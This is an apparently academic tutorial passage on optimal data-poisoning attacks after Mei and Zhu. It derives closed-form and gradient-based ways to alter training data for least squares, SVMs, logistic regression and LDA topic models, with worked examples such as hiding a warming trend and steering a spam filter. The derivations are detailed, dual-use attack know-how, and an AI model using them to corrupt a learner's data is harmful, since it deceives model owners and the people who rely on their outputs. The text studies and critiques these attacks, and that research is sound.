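Some attackers will accept any model that meets a condition, instead of aiming for a single model. For example, an attacker who wants to hide a falling trend will accept any line whose slope is not negative, whatever its intercept. This is still close to teaching, since the attacker knows in advance which models are acceptable and looks for the data that lead to one of them with the least effort.

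### Linear regression when only the responses may change

Hiding a trend is also the case in which the role of the effort function is easiest to see. Suppose that the victim fits a straight line with an intercept by ordinary least squares. The attacker cannot touch the x values but can add any amount δᵢ to each response yᵢ. Write x̄ for the mean of the x values and S for their spread, Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². The fitted slope is

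b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / S

The slope is a weighted sum of the responses, so the attack changes it by Σ(xᵢ − x̄)δᵢ / S. To make the line flat, the attacker needs

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)δᵢ = −bS

Many sets of changes satisfy this equation, and the effort function determines which of them is best. (Overshooting zero only adds effort, so the best attack stops at a flat line.)

Take first the squared ℓ2 effort, Σδᵢ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of the left-hand side is at most S · Σδᵢ². The square of the right-hand side is b²S², so Σδᵢ² must be at least b²S. The two are equal only if the changes are proportional to xᵢ − x̄, and the equation then fixes them as

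δᵢ = −b(xᵢ − x̄)

The minimum squared effort is therefore the squared slope times the spread of x. The attack that achieves this minimum subtracts the fitted trend from the data without changing the mean response or any point's residual, its distance from the fitted line.

For the ℓ1 effort, Σ|δᵢ|, let M be the distance from x̄ to the farthest x value. No point has a weight larger than M, so |Σ(xᵢ − x̄)δᵢ| is at most M · Σ|δᵢ|, and the effort must be at least |b|S/M. The attacker achieves this minimum by changing one point at distance M by |b|S/M and leaving the others alone.

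The difference comes from how much effort each function assigns to a second change to the same point. Under ℓ1 effort, every unit of change adds the same amount, so the attacker changes only a point at one end, where each unit moves the slope most. Under squared effort, the first unit of change to a point adds 1 and the second adds 3, so spreading the changes across points takes less effort. Mei and Zhu give both solutions for regressions with any number of features. The reasoning is the same, but the weights come from the matrix formula for least squares.

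For example, let x be −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and y be 2, 1, 0, −1, −2. The slope is −1, the spread is 10, and the attacker needs Σxᵢδᵢ = 10. The table shows four ways to reach that sum.

| Attack | Responses afterwards | Sum of squared changes | Sum of absolute changes | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add xᵢ to each response | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Add 5 to the last response | 2, 1, 0, −1, 3 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
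| Move four responses by 5/3 | 1/3, −2/3, 0, 2/3, −1/3 | 11.1 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Reorder the responses | −1, 2, 0, −2, 1 | 20 | 8 | 3 |

Adding xᵢ to each response is best under squared effort, and changing one end point is best under ℓ1 effort. For the same ℓ1 effort, the attacker could subtract 5 from the first response or split the change between the two ends, since both ends are at distance 2 from the centre. Moving four responses by 5/3 is best for keeping the largest single change small. The reordering is not optimal under any of these measures, but it keeps the same five responses in the victim's data, an advantage the measures don't include.

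The same case shows that the three forms of the problem can give the same attack. With squared effort, moving the slope from −1 to s takes an effort of 10(s + 1)². A budget of 2.5 therefore lets the attacker reach a slope of −0.5, and the least effort needed to reach −0.5 is 2.5. The weighted sum with risk s² and η = 0.1 is s² + (s + 1)², which is also smallest at s = −0.5. In all three forms, the attacker adds half of xᵢ to each response.

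### Hiding a warming trend at Lake Mendota

Mei and Zhu tried both attacks on the number of days per year that Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, was frozen between 1900 and 2000. Least squares on the 101 clean data points gives a slope of about −0.1, which means that the ice season became some ten days shorter over the century. The fictitious attacker wants to hide this sign of warming by making the slope zero or positive. (The paper prints this condition with the inequality the wrong way round, but the results match the stated goal.)

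Both attacks produced a flat line. The attack with squared ℓ2 effort pivoted the data around the middle of the century, and the attack with ℓ1 effort moved only the last point. If we take the slope to be exactly −0.1, the formulas above give the sizes of these changes, using 85,850 as the spread of the years. Under squared ℓ2 effort, the attacker subtracts 5 days from the value for 1900, adds 5 days to the value for 2000, and changes the years in between by less, leaving 1950 unchanged. Under ℓ1 effort, the attacker adds about 172 days to the value for 2000.

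That second number is absurd for this lake. According to the State Climatology Office's *Madison Lakes Ice Summary* (2010), the longest ice cover on record lasted 161 days, in the winter of 1880–81, and only one winter up to 2010 had fewer than 47 days. The falsified figure for 2000 would therefore be at least 219 days. Under the formula, changing 1900 instead would work equally well, because the two years are equally far from the middle, but subtracting 172 days from the 1900 figure would give a negative number of frozen days. Mei and Zhu's attack space allows both changes because the attacker can add any real number to any response.

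The attack hides a real trend. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that the average ice cover on Madison's lakes has shortened by a month or more since records began. *History of Ice Freezing and Thawing on Lake Mendota* gives Mendota's long-run average as 102 days and its latest five-year average as 74. Someone who remembers recent winters might doubt a flat line no matter how the individual records look.

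### Effort as a stand-in for the risk of detection

The objective includes effort mainly because of the risk of detection, but neither of Mei and Zhu's two effort functions measures that risk. In the lake example, the attack with the least ℓ1 effort contains a value that anyone who knows the lake would reject. If the attacker could change each year by at most 50 days, the best ℓ1 attack would alter three years by 50 days and a fourth by about 23. The total effort would rise only from 172 to 173 days, but the attack would be much harder to spot. So an attack can be optimal under the framework and still be a poor choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Mei and Zhu do say that the effort function is problem-specific, and Zhu and colleagues describe the norm in the similar formula for test-time attacks as only a "surrogate" for perceptual distance.

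There is no agreed replacement. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues find no general agreement on how to define the risk of detection, and Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, say there is no standard way to measure how stealthy a poisoning attack is.

The effort function should at least rank attacks in the order the victim's checks would catch them. If the victim compares the list of responses with an old copy but ignores their order, the reordering in the table is the safest of the four attacks, even though it has the highest ℓ1 effort and the second-highest squared effort. Absolute checks, such as a rule that a number of days cannot be negative, belong in the attack space, so the effort function only has to measure suspicion that varies by degree.

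The function should also account for how much clean data vary naturally. A five-day change is small for a lake whose ice has lasted anywhere from 21 to 161 days, but large for the length of a calendar month. One measure that does this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of the data with and without the attack. It is the average strength of the evidence of an attack that poisoned data give an observer who knows both distributions. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) uses it for false readings in control systems, where the attacker weighs disruption of the system against the divergence in the measurements.

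If clean responses scatter around a known line as a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this measure is proportional to squared effort, because the KL divergence of the attack is Σδᵢ²/(2σ²). With an assumed σ of 20 days for Lake Mendota, the divergence is about 1.1 for the attack that changes nearly every year and about 37 for the attack on a single year. The poisoned data are then typically about 3 times as probable under the attack as under no attack in the first case, and about 10¹⁶ times in the second. This is a reasonable case for preferring squared effort here, but it assumes an observer who already knows the true trend and so has little need for the regression. A victim who has only the poisoned data sees the same residuals as before the attack, so even squared effort overstates the risk of detection by that victim.

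How easily an attack is detected therefore depends as much on the information available to the detector as on the size of the change. Mohus and colleagues rank attacks by the statistics of the clean data that a simple detector would need: the number of examples, the distribution of each feature, or the joint distribution of pairs of features. Their ranking would separate the reordering from the other three attacks in the table, because only the reordering preserves the distribution of the responses. The two lake attacks would rank together, since both alter the distribution of ice durations, though one does so slightly and the other greatly. A good effort function would have to account for both the kind of change and its size.

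The attacker's cost can include effort as well as the risk of detection. An attacker who has to break into a separate system for each record has a reason to change few of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the training data come from many sensors of the same make. Once the attacker can compromise one sensor, compromising the others takes little extra effort, and it is often better to falsify many readings slightly than a few heavily. A single number for the cost can hide the difference between these two kinds of attack. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), which studies attacks that make a model misclassify inputs containing a trigger, measures the cost by two quantities, the share of the data that the attacker corrupts and the visibility of the trigger. Its "budget curve" gives the visibility an attack needs for each share.

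Researchers can partly test how good a proposed effort function is by running attacks of different sizes against real detectors. *Pick your Poison* (2023) does this for image classifiers, measuring effort by the number of poisoned samples. For a well-known attack called BadNets with 4,000 poisoned samples, the paper's detector scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of poisoned models from clean ones. Such a test covers only the detectors used, so an effort function that predicts the results of one victim's checks well may fail for a victim who checks something else.

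## How the attack is computed for support vector machines and logistic regression

In the least squares example, a formula gave the fitted slope in terms of the data, so finding the best attack took only a few lines of algebra. Support vector machines and logistic regression have no such formula. The only direct way to find out what they learn from altered data is to train them on it, and an attacker who can change 57 features in each of 4,601 emails can't try every combination. Mei and Zhu instead replace the learner with the equations that its solution satisfies. Those equations also determine how the model changes when the data changes slightly, which lets the attacker improve an attack step by step.

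### From two nested problems to one

The attacker's problem contains the condition that θ̂ minimizes the learner's objective on D. The KKT conditions express the same thing without mentioning a minimization. For a learner without constraints, they are the balance of pulls already used for the teaching dimension. For a learner with constraints, they attach a number called a multiplier to each constraint, which measures how hard that constraint pushes on the solution. There are then four requirements:

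- The slope of the objective and the pushes of the constraints cancel (stationarity).
- The solution satisfies every constraint (primal feasibility).
- No inequality constraint has a negative multiplier (dual feasibility).
- An inequality that holds with room to spare has multiplier zero (complementary slackness).

Mei and Zhu put these conditions in place of the inner problem:

minimize R(θ) + η · E(D, D0) over D, θ and the multipliers, subject to the learner's KKT conditions and D in the attack space

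The attacker now chooses the data and the model together, but may only choose pairs that satisfy the conditions.

This replacement is exact if the learner's problem is convex and regular. Convexity ensures that any model satisfying the conditions is a global minimum, so the attacker can't pick a model that the learner would never return. Regularity, a technical condition on the constraints, ensures that every minimum satisfies the conditions, so the replacement doesn't exclude any model the learner could return. Without convexity, the conditions could also hold at saddle points and poor local minima, as happens with topic models.

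An exact reformulation can still be hard to solve. The learner's problem is convex in θ for fixed data, but the attacker varies both, and the KKT conditions contain products of features and parameters. The pairs of data and parameters that satisfy these conditions therefore usually form a curved set, on which a search can get stuck at a local optimum. The 2019 survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* describes the KKT replacement as available for certain convex learners, and calls computing the optimal training set in general an open problem, especially for learners without a closed-form solution.

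### How the model responds to a small change

Write the equations among the KKT conditions as f(D, θ) = 0, leaving out the multipliers for simplicity. For given data, these equations determine the model, so the model is a function of the data even though nobody can write that function down. Mathematicians call it an implicit function. If the data change slightly, the model has to change in such a way that f remains zero. The implicit function theorem turns this requirement into a derivative:

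∂θ/∂D = −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂D

The last factor gives how much a change in the data violates the equations if the model stays fixed. The inverse converts this into the change in the model that makes the equations hold again. The theorem requires f to be smooth and the Jacobian matrix ∂f/∂θ to be invertible. If the Jacobian isn't invertible, the model may be able to move in some direction while the equations still hold, in which case the data don't determine a unique response.

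The earlier ridge example is a simple case of this calculation. A learner with λ = 1 is trained on one example at x = 1 with label y. The learned slope w satisfies w = y − w, so f = 2w − y is zero at the solution. The derivative of f is 2 with respect to w and −1 with respect to y, so the slope changes by ½ for each unit of change in the label. The formula w = y/2 gives the same rate, but the calculation doesn't require it.

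With this derivative, the attacker can improve the data as follows:

1. Train the learner on the current data.
2. Compute ∂θ/∂D at the model it returns.
3. Multiply the gradient of the risk with respect to θ by this derivative, and add the gradient of the effort term. The result shows how the attacker's objective responds to each number in the data.
4. Move the data a short distance in the direction that lowers the objective. If the result lies outside the attack space, replace it with the nearest data set inside (the projection).
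5. Retrain, and repeat until the objective stops falling.

Suppose the attacker of the ridge learner wants slope 2, starts from the label 2 and uses the risk ½(w − 2)², with no penalty on effort. The learned slope is initially 1, so the gradient with respect to the label is (1 − 2) × ½ = −½. A gradient descent step with step size 1 raises the label to 2.5 and the slope to 1.25. The next two steps give labels of about 2.88 and 3.16, and the sequence approaches 4, where the learned slope is exactly 2.

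Mei and Zhu's general formula for the update has a plus sign where it should have a minus. In the ridge example, the plus sign would lower the label to 1.5 and the slope to 0.75, further from the target. Their general formula for the gradient also leaves out the effort term, although they include it for the SVM. Both are probably writing errors, since a program with the wrong sign could not have produced the results they report.

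The effort term changes where the search ends. If the attacker adds a penalty of (η/2)(y − 2)² with η = 0.25, the best label is 3 and the slope is only 1.5. At that point, a small further increase in the label would lower the risk by as much as it would raise the penalty. Any attack that minimizes a weighted sum of this kind also stops short of the target, because the squared risk is flat there and the attacker can reduce effort with a negligible loss of accuracy.

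The procedure requires changes that can be arbitrarily small. An attacker can change a word frequency or a regression response slightly, but can't move a label slightly from "spam" towards "not spam". Mei and Zhu leave such discrete changes to future work. In their attacks on the two classifiers, the attacker can set any feature of any example to any real number but can't change the labels. Every step therefore stays within the attack space, so the projection changes nothing.

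### Logistic regression

Logistic regression fits the procedure well because its loss is smooth. Leave out the bias for the moment. As before, example i has the margin mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ) and pulls with strength pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^mᵢ), and the balance is the learner's only KKT condition:

f = λw − Σ pᵢyᵢxᵢ = 0

To obtain the Jacobian, differentiate f with respect to w. A change in w alters every margin and therefore every pᵢ, whose derivative with respect to the margin is −pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Writing sᵢ for pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the result is

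H = λI + Σ sᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and xᵢxᵢᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of example i's features. H is also the matrix of second derivatives of the learner's objective. Since λ is positive and the other terms can't be negative, H always has an inverse.

Moving a single example xᵢ changes f in two ways. It changes the direction in which the example pulls, and, because the margin changes, it also changes how hard the example pulls. Together with the inverse of H, these give

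∂w/∂xᵢ = H⁻¹(pᵢyᵢI − sᵢxᵢwᵀ)

The two effects can oppose each other. Take a single feature and a positive example at some x above zero that the model classifies correctly. Moving the example outward increases x, which multiplies the example's pull in the balance, but it also weakens the pull because the model fits the example better. The formula shows that the weight rises if the example's margin is below about 1.28 and falls if it is above. This is also the margin at which a logistic example contributes most to teaching a target. An attacker who wants a larger weight would therefore move examples with margins below this value outward and those above it inward.

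The complete derivative is large. With 57 weights and 57 features in each of 4,601 emails, it has almost 15 million entries. But the attacker doesn't need to compute them all, because only the product with the gradient of the risk matters. For the risk ½‖w − w*‖² that Mei and Zhu use, one can first solve Hv = w − w* for the vector v, which is a system of 57 equations. The gradient of the risk with respect to example i is then

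pᵢyᵢv − sᵢ(xᵢ·v)w

and this takes only a few operations per feature. If the effort term is (η/2)‖X − X0‖², where X and X0 are the altered and clean tables of features, its gradient for that example is η times the change made to it so far.

Mei and Zhu's printed formula for H mistakenly uses λ, their weight on effort, where it should use μ, the regularization weight. In their experiment, λ is 0.01. The learner's parameter C is also 0.01, but C multiplies the loss, so μ is 1/C, or 100. A program that followed the printed formula would therefore use a value 10,000 times too small.

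The formula also ignores the bias b in the paper's logistic regression. The KKT condition for b is Σ pᵢyᵢ = 0, which means that the contributions of the positive and negative examples cancel. The paper leaves this condition out and so treats the bias as fixed while the data change. Suppose there is a positive example at 3 and a negative one at 1, and λ is chosen (about 0.54) so that the learned weight is 1. If both examples move right by the same small distance, the boundary moves with them and the weight stays at 1. Without the bias condition, the formula predicts that the weight falls by about 0.03 when the examples move by 0.1. Treating the bias as the unpenalized weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, and that the attacker can't change, corrects the error. The matrix H then gains one row and one column, and it remains invertible.

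### Which points can move a support vector machine

The SVM in the paper minimizes ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ), where the margin mᵢ now includes the bias. Dividing by C gives the form used so far, with λ = 1/C. To write the KKT conditions, one replaces each hinge loss with an extra variable that has to be at least 0 and at least 1 − mᵢ. The multipliers of these constraints then determine the model:

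w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

The number αᵢ is C times the strength of example i's pull. Biggio and colleagues call examples with a margin above 1 reserve points (α = 0), those with a margin of exactly 1 margin points (α from 0 to C), and those with a margin below 1 error points (α = C).

A small change to a reserve point does not change the model, because the point's margin stays above 1, its α stays zero, and the old solution still satisfies every condition. To use such a point, an attacker has to move it far enough to reach the margin. Mei and Zhu say that a change affects the weights only if the point incurs hinge loss. This leaves out the margin points, which have zero loss but help determine the boundary.

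Logistic regression has no reserve points, since every example affects the learned weights at least a little. But the effect shrinks quickly as the margin grows. At a margin of 5 its strength is below 0.01, so the gradient for such an example is also close to zero.

Changing an error point or a margin point alters w directly, because its features appear in the sum. It also alters w indirectly, because the α values of the margin points adjust to keep those points at a margin of exactly 1. Biggio and colleagues account for this adjustment by differentiating the margin conditions together with Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, which gives a small system of linear equations for the changes in b and in the α values of the margin points.

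Mei and Zhu's printed derivative for the SVM treats all the α values as constants, so it gives the effect of moving example i as αᵢyᵢ in the feature that moves. (Their printed KKT condition also puts αᵢ in front of the sum over i, where it has no meaning, instead of inside it.) Two small data sets with a single feature and C = 1 show how far off the derivative can be.

In the first example, the margin points are a positive example at 1 and a negative one at −1, and the error points are a positive example at −0.2 and a negative one at 0.2. The SVM learns w = 1 and b = 0. The error points have α = 1 and the margin points have α = 0.7, so w = 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1. If the attacker moves the positive error point to −0.1, the printed formula predicts that w rises by 0.1. But the α values of the margin points fall to 0.65 and w stays at 1, because the two margin points alone determine w and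 b. The same can happen with more features. With 11 features and a bias, 12 margin points in general position fix the model, and a small change to any error point then has no effect.

The second data set has only a positive example at a and a negative one at −a. If a is above about 0.71, both are margin points and the SVM learns w = 1/a, so moving the points apart widens the margin and shrinks the weight. The printed derivative has the right size here but the wrong sign, so an attacker who followed it to raise the weight would move the points apart and lower the weight instead.

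### The kink and the claim of convexity

The hinge loss has a sharp corner at a margin of 1, so the α values are smooth functions of the data only while every example stays in its group. When a point changes groups, the derivative can jump. For example, if the two points above are within 0.71 of zero, they are error points, both α values equal C, and the weight is w = 2a. At 0.71, the derivative of w with respect to a jumps from 2 to −2, and the implicit function theorem doesn't apply.

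Biggio and colleagues met the same difficulty in their attack, which moves a single added point. Their gradient is valid only while no point changes groups, and it is hard to predict how large a step can be before one does. They therefore take small steps of fixed length and update the SVM after each one. If the attack point starts too close to the boundary of its class, it may become a reserve point, which stops the search. They describe the surface they search as non-convex and claim only to find good local maxima.

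Mei and Zhu go further, listing a convex solution among the advantages of their SVM attack over the earlier one and citing their longer 2014 technical report for the proof. But the attack problem for the two-point data set, which is an instance of their setting, is not convex. Suppose the clean points are at 4 and −4, the target weight is 2, and the weight on effort is 0.1, as in their SVM experiment. The table shows the attacker's objective as the two points move towards zero by equal amounts.

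| Position of the points | Learned weight | Attacker's objective |
|---|---|---|
| ±4 (clean data) | 0.25 | 1.53 |
| ±3.15 | 0.32 | 1.49 |
| ±1.83 | 0.55 | 1.53 |
| ±0.71 | 1.41 | 1.26 |

These data sets all lie on one straight line. Along it the objective falls to 1.49, rises to 1.53 and then falls to 1.26, so it isn't convex, because a convex function can't fall again after rising. An attacker who starts from the clean data, uses the correct derivative and takes small steps stops at ±3.15, where the weight has barely changed. The best attack moves the points to ±0.71, exactly at the kink. No attack on these two points reaches the target weight of 2, since the largest weight they can produce is 1.41.

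The claim would be true if the α values were constants, as in the printed derivative. The weights would then be a linear function of the features, and the attacker's objective would be a convex quadratic. But training the SVM recomputes the α values for each training set, so this is a simpler problem than the one Mei and Zhu set out to solve. For both classifiers, "optimal attack" in the experiments below therefore means the best attack gradient descent found.

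### Making alcohol decide the quality of wine

Mei and Zhu tested the SVM attack on a public data set of about 1,600 red wines, each with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score. They gave each feature a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and split the wines into good and bad at a score of 5. The learner was the SVM in LIBLINEAR, a widely used package for linear classifiers. They used cross-validation to set C to 1, and the attacker knows this value.

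The fictitious attacker wants it to seem that only alcohol is related to wine quality. Mei and Zhu relabelled the wines according to whether their alcohol content was above average, trained a second SVM on these labels and took its weights as the target w*. Alcohol has by far the largest weight in this model. The attacker must then bring the learner's weights close to w* by changing only the features and keeping the original labels.

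For comparison, they ran what they call a naive attack, which takes each wine on which the target model has nonzero hinge loss and moves it to the nearest point where that loss is zero. Both attacks brought the risk down to zero, but the gradient method required an effort of 370, 28 percent less than the naive attack's 515. Almost all of the gradient method's changes were to alcohol, which it adjusted until the feature appeared to correlate strongly with quality.

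The reported risk of zero must be either an approximation or the value at a point that was not quite the minimum. As the ridge example showed, a weighted sum of risk and effort is never smallest at a risk of exactly zero unless training on the clean data already produces the target. It is also unclear whether the effort figures include the factor η/2 from the effort function, but this does not affect the comparison between the two attacks.

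The naive attack changes the training data more than necessary because it treats each wine separately and removes every error. An SVM learns w* if the weighted sum of the examples equals w* and the other conditions hold. These conditions allow error points, and large errors in one direction can cancel errors in the other. A method that takes all the wines into account can therefore succeed with smaller changes.

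It is more surprising that the method worked at all if it used the printed derivative, which was wrong in both of the small examples. It probably worked because the trained SVM responds more smoothly to changes in 1,600 overlapping examples than in two or four. Each step moves many wines at once, and many of them change groups when the SVM is retrained, so the model can move even if a tiny change to one wine would have had no effect. The printed derivative may then point roughly in the right direction. Because that direction may be only approximate, the reported attack, which Mei and Zhu checked by retraining the SVM, is more trustworthy than any claim that it requires the least change to the training data.

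### Removing the weight of one word

The attack on logistic regression used Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features each. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, some features measure runs of capital letters, such as the length of the longest run, although Mei and Zhu describe every feature as the percentage of some word or character in the email. The learner was LIBLINEAR's logistic regression with C = 0.01, again chosen by cross-validation.

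Here the attacker wants the spam filter to ignore the word "credit", which is informative in the clean data. Mei and Zhu constructed the target weights, w*, by setting the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email and training the filter on the result. These weights are zero for "credit" and similar to the original weights elsewhere. The doctored data set served as the baseline attack, since training on it produces w* by construction. Its effort was 390. The gradient method brought the risk to zero with an effort of 232, about 41 percent less, by lowering the frequency of "credit" in spam and raising it in legitimate emails.

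For the learner to give "credit" zero weight, the products of the word's frequency in each email and that email's pull must add up to zero. The pull is positive for spam and negative for legitimate email. The attack takes less effort than the baseline because the terms only have to cancel, whereas the baseline makes every term zero.

In fact, an attacker who changes only the "credit" column can find the least effort without any gradient descent. At the target, "credit" has no weight, so changing its frequency doesn't alter any margin or any pull. The conditions for the other 56 features and the bias already hold, because the target was trained on data in which those features are unchanged. What remains is a single linear equation for the "credit" frequencies, of the same kind as the equation for flattening a regression line. The smallest squared change is again proportional to each example's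 coefficient, which here is the pull gᵢ = pᵢyᵢ at the target:

δᵢ = −gᵢ · (Σ gⱼcⱼ) / Σ gⱼ²

where cⱼ is the frequency of "credit" in email j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this attack never needs more effort than the baseline. It also lowers the word's frequency in spam and raises it in legitimate email, the same pattern that the gradient method found. Mei and Zhu didn't compare their method with it, so their result leaves open how much gradient descent gains over a one-line formula. (It could gain something, since it can also change the other columns.)

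The formula can take less effort than the baseline but produce an impossible word frequency. Suppose that there are four emails, two spam with pulls of 0.5 and two legitimate with pulls of −0.5, and that "credit" makes up 2 percent of the first spam email and doesn't occur in the others. The baseline lowers the 2 percent to zero, for a squared effort of 4. The formula lowers the word's frequency by 0.5 percentage points in both spam emails and raises it by the same amount in both legitimate ones, for a squared effort of 1. But the frequency in the second spam email is then −0.5 percent.

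No email can have a negative word frequency. If the attack space excludes negative frequencies, the best attack lowers the word's frequency in the first spam email by two thirds, raises it in each legitimate email by two thirds and leaves the second spam email unchanged. The squared effort is then about 1.33, a third more than without the restriction. Mei and Zhu's attack space doesn't exclude negative frequencies, and "credit" makes up less than 0.1 percent of the average email in Spambase, so there is little room to lower its frequency in most spam. Some of the effort of 232 may therefore have gone into changes that no real email could show. The restriction would be easy to add, because the projection step would only have to replace negative frequencies with zero.

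Realistic features would also depend on each other. Adding the word "credit" to an email makes the email longer, so every other word makes up a slightly smaller percentage of it. A wine with more alcohol usually has a lower density, yet the attack can raise one without changing the other. A check of how features vary together would find such changes, which a check of individual features might miss. The effort function in both experiments adds up squared changes, so it treats all these cases alike. Mei and Zhu did not run a detector on the poisoned data.

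The experiments show that the procedure can steer both learners to a chosen model on real data of moderate size. Each experiment used one data set, one target and one setting of the effort weight. Mei and Zhu didn't vary the starting point of the search in either experiment, which would be the simplest check for poor local optima. They measured success only by the distance between the learned weights and w*, and didn't report how the poisoned spam filter classified new emails. A filter that ignores "credit" may still catch most of the messages that contain it, because other words and runs of capital letters still count as evidence of spam.

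## Steering the topics of a topic model

A topic model sorts a collection of documents by subject without being told what the subjects are. Unlike the spam filter and the wine classifier, it learns without labels, and its training problem isn't convex. In *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Mei and Zhu (2015) attack latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), one of the most popular topic models. They ask how an attacker can change a collection as little as possible so that LDA shows its user the topics the attacker wants. They expect such attacks because LDA's output sometimes affects decisions, including financial ones.

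### How LDA finds topics

LDA models every document as a mixture of topics and every topic as a probability distribution over the vocabulary. A speech in Congress might be 70 percent about a war and 30 percent about the budget. The model generates each word of the speech by drawing one of the two topics in those proportions and then drawing a word from that topic. The learner receives only each document's word counts and infers the topics and proportions from them. Users usually judge what a topic is about from its ten or so most probable words.

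The exact answer is a posterior distribution that is too expensive to compute. Variational inference looks instead for the closest distribution, in KL divergence, within a simpler family. Write n_dw for the number of times word w occurs in document d. The learner then has to find three sets of numbers:

- r_dwk is the share of word w in document d that the learner credits to topic k. These shares add up to 1 over all topics.
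- u_dk is the weight of topic k in document d.
- t_kw is the weight of word w in topic k. Dividing it by the total weight of all words in the topic gives the word's probability.

At a solution, the numbers satisfy three sets of equations:

u_dk = a + Σ_w n_dw r_dwk

t_kw = b + Σ_d n_dw r_dwk

r_dwk ∝ exp(ψ(u_dk) + ψ(t_kw) − ψ(Σ_v t_kv))

The constants a and b come from the prior, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. If ψ is treated as a logarithm, the third equation makes the share proportional to the topic's weight in the document times the word's probability in the topic. The first two equations add up the shares, by document and by topic. Since each set of numbers depends on the others, the learner starts from a guess and updates the sets in turn until they reach a fixed point, where they stop changing.

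### Turning the equations into an attack

The attacker wants to move one word into or out of a topic's ten most probable words. As with the two classifiers, Mei and Zhu replace the learner with its KKT conditions, which here are the three sets of equations, and optimize the training data by gradient descent. But the method needs some changes to work on text.

Word counts are whole numbers, but gradient descent needs small changes, so Mei and Zhu let the counts be real numbers during the search. The equations still work when a count is fractional, such as 2.3.

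The implicit function theorem also requires inverting the Jacobian, which is far too large. With ten topics and 2,740 documents of 100 different words each, there are 2.74 million shares, and the part of the Jacobian that relates the shares to one another has about 7.5 trillion entries. Mei and Zhu replace the inverse with an approximation that is easy to compute, so the search follows an approximate gradient.

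Finally, they round the counts back to whole numbers, which can erase some of the changes the search found. If the best relaxed attack adds 0.3 occurrences of a word to each of 1,000 documents, rounding to the nearest whole number removes all 300 added occurrences. Rounding does less damage to an attack that changes counts by about one whole word in fewer documents.

### Why the choice of documents matters

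If all the shares are held fixed, adding one occurrence of word w to document d raises the word's weight in topic k by r_dwk, by the second equation, and leaves the weights of the other words in that topic unchanged. LDA divides all the weights in a topic by the same total, so the ranking of words within the topic depends only on these weights. An added word therefore helps the attacker most where LDA assigns the largest share of it to the target topic.

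Suppose the attacker wants to promote a word in topic A. The word is currently ten times as probable in topic B as in A, and its weight in A must rise by 80 to reach the top ten. For documents that contain only these two topics, the third equation (again with logarithms in place of ψ) gives the following numbers.

| Proportion of topic A in the document | Share of an added word credited to A | Additions needed |
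|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.91 | 88 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 169 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 880 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 7,280 |

An attacker who edits documents divided evenly between topics A and B needs ten times as many additions as one who edits documents almost entirely about A. In the evenly divided documents, most of the added weight goes to B, where the word was already common. Likewise, removing a word from a topic's top ten takes the fewest deletions in documents where LDA assigns nearly every occurrence of the word to that topic.

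The numbers in the last column are too high because the shares don't stay fixed. As the word gains weight in A, LDA assigns more of its occurrences to A in every document, including those the attacker never touched. If the word became equally probable in both topics, A's share of its occurrences in an evenly divided document would rise from 0.09 to 0.5. The attack therefore gets easier as it proceeds, and the exact derivative would take this into account. But the attacker still has to start this feedback, which takes the fewest additions in documents about A.

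### A weaker guarantee than for convex learners

Unlike the KKT conditions of a convex learner, LDA's equations also hold at poor local optima and at some useless solutions. For example, suppose all K topics have the same word weights and every document gives the topics equal weight. Each share is then 1/K, and all three sets of equations hold. A learner avoids this solution only because it starts from a guess in which the topics differ.

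Even a good solution is never unique, because renumbering its topics gives another solution that fits the corpus equally well. This doesn't matter to a user who reads the word lists. The larger problem is that different starting guesses can lead to topics with different content. LDA's result therefore depends on both the corpus and the starting point, whereas the framework assumes a learner A(D) that depends only on the data.

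An attacker who follows the gradient tracks one solution as the corpus changes. A victim who trains from another starting point may reach a different one, where the same edits have a different effect. The attacker's search can also stop at a local optimum, as it could with the SVM. Mei and Zhu therefore claim an efficient solution only "up to local optima". Retraining on the poisoned data can confirm that an attack works, but not that it is the smallest.

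### Debates in Congress

One of the two corpora consists of 2,740 documents from debates in the US Congress. Mei and Zhu brought "marijuana" into the top ten words of a topic by changing 0.08 percent of the corpus, or about 350 tokens (word occurrences) in 320 documents. A user who saw the new list would probably think marijuana was one of the main subjects of those debates. In a second attack, they moved "Iraq" from a topic's top ten down to rank 12 by changing 0.05 percent of the corpus.

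These percentages imply a corpus of roughly 440,000 tokens, so the second attack changed about 220. The percentages are small partly because a corpus contains many words and a top-ten list depends on few of them. To get "marijuana" into the list, the attacker only has to close the gap between its weight and that of the word in tenth place. That gap varies from topic to topic, and the same attack on a topic whose tenth word is much more frequent would require more changes.

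Moving "Iraq" to rank 12 is also a modest success, since anyone who prints the topic's top 15 words instead of its top ten will still see it. Topic models can give somewhat different word lists when retrained from another starting point, so a shift of a few places could in principle occur without any attack. Random edits are a useful comparison because they change the corpus without aiming at the target. They were less effective than the optimized edits in Mei and Zhu's experiments, as one would expect if most randomly chosen documents give the target topic only a small share of an added word.

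The attack on "marijuana" looks less discreet when measured by the share of documents it changed, which was almost 12 percent, usually by a single token. A victim who compared 20 random documents with the original transcripts would have a better than 90 percent chance of finding at least one altered document. Without the originals, one extra or missing word in a long speech is hard to notice. An attacker worried about comparisons with the originals would want an effort function that counts altered documents, and would probably make several changes in each.

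### New Year's wishes and whole sentences

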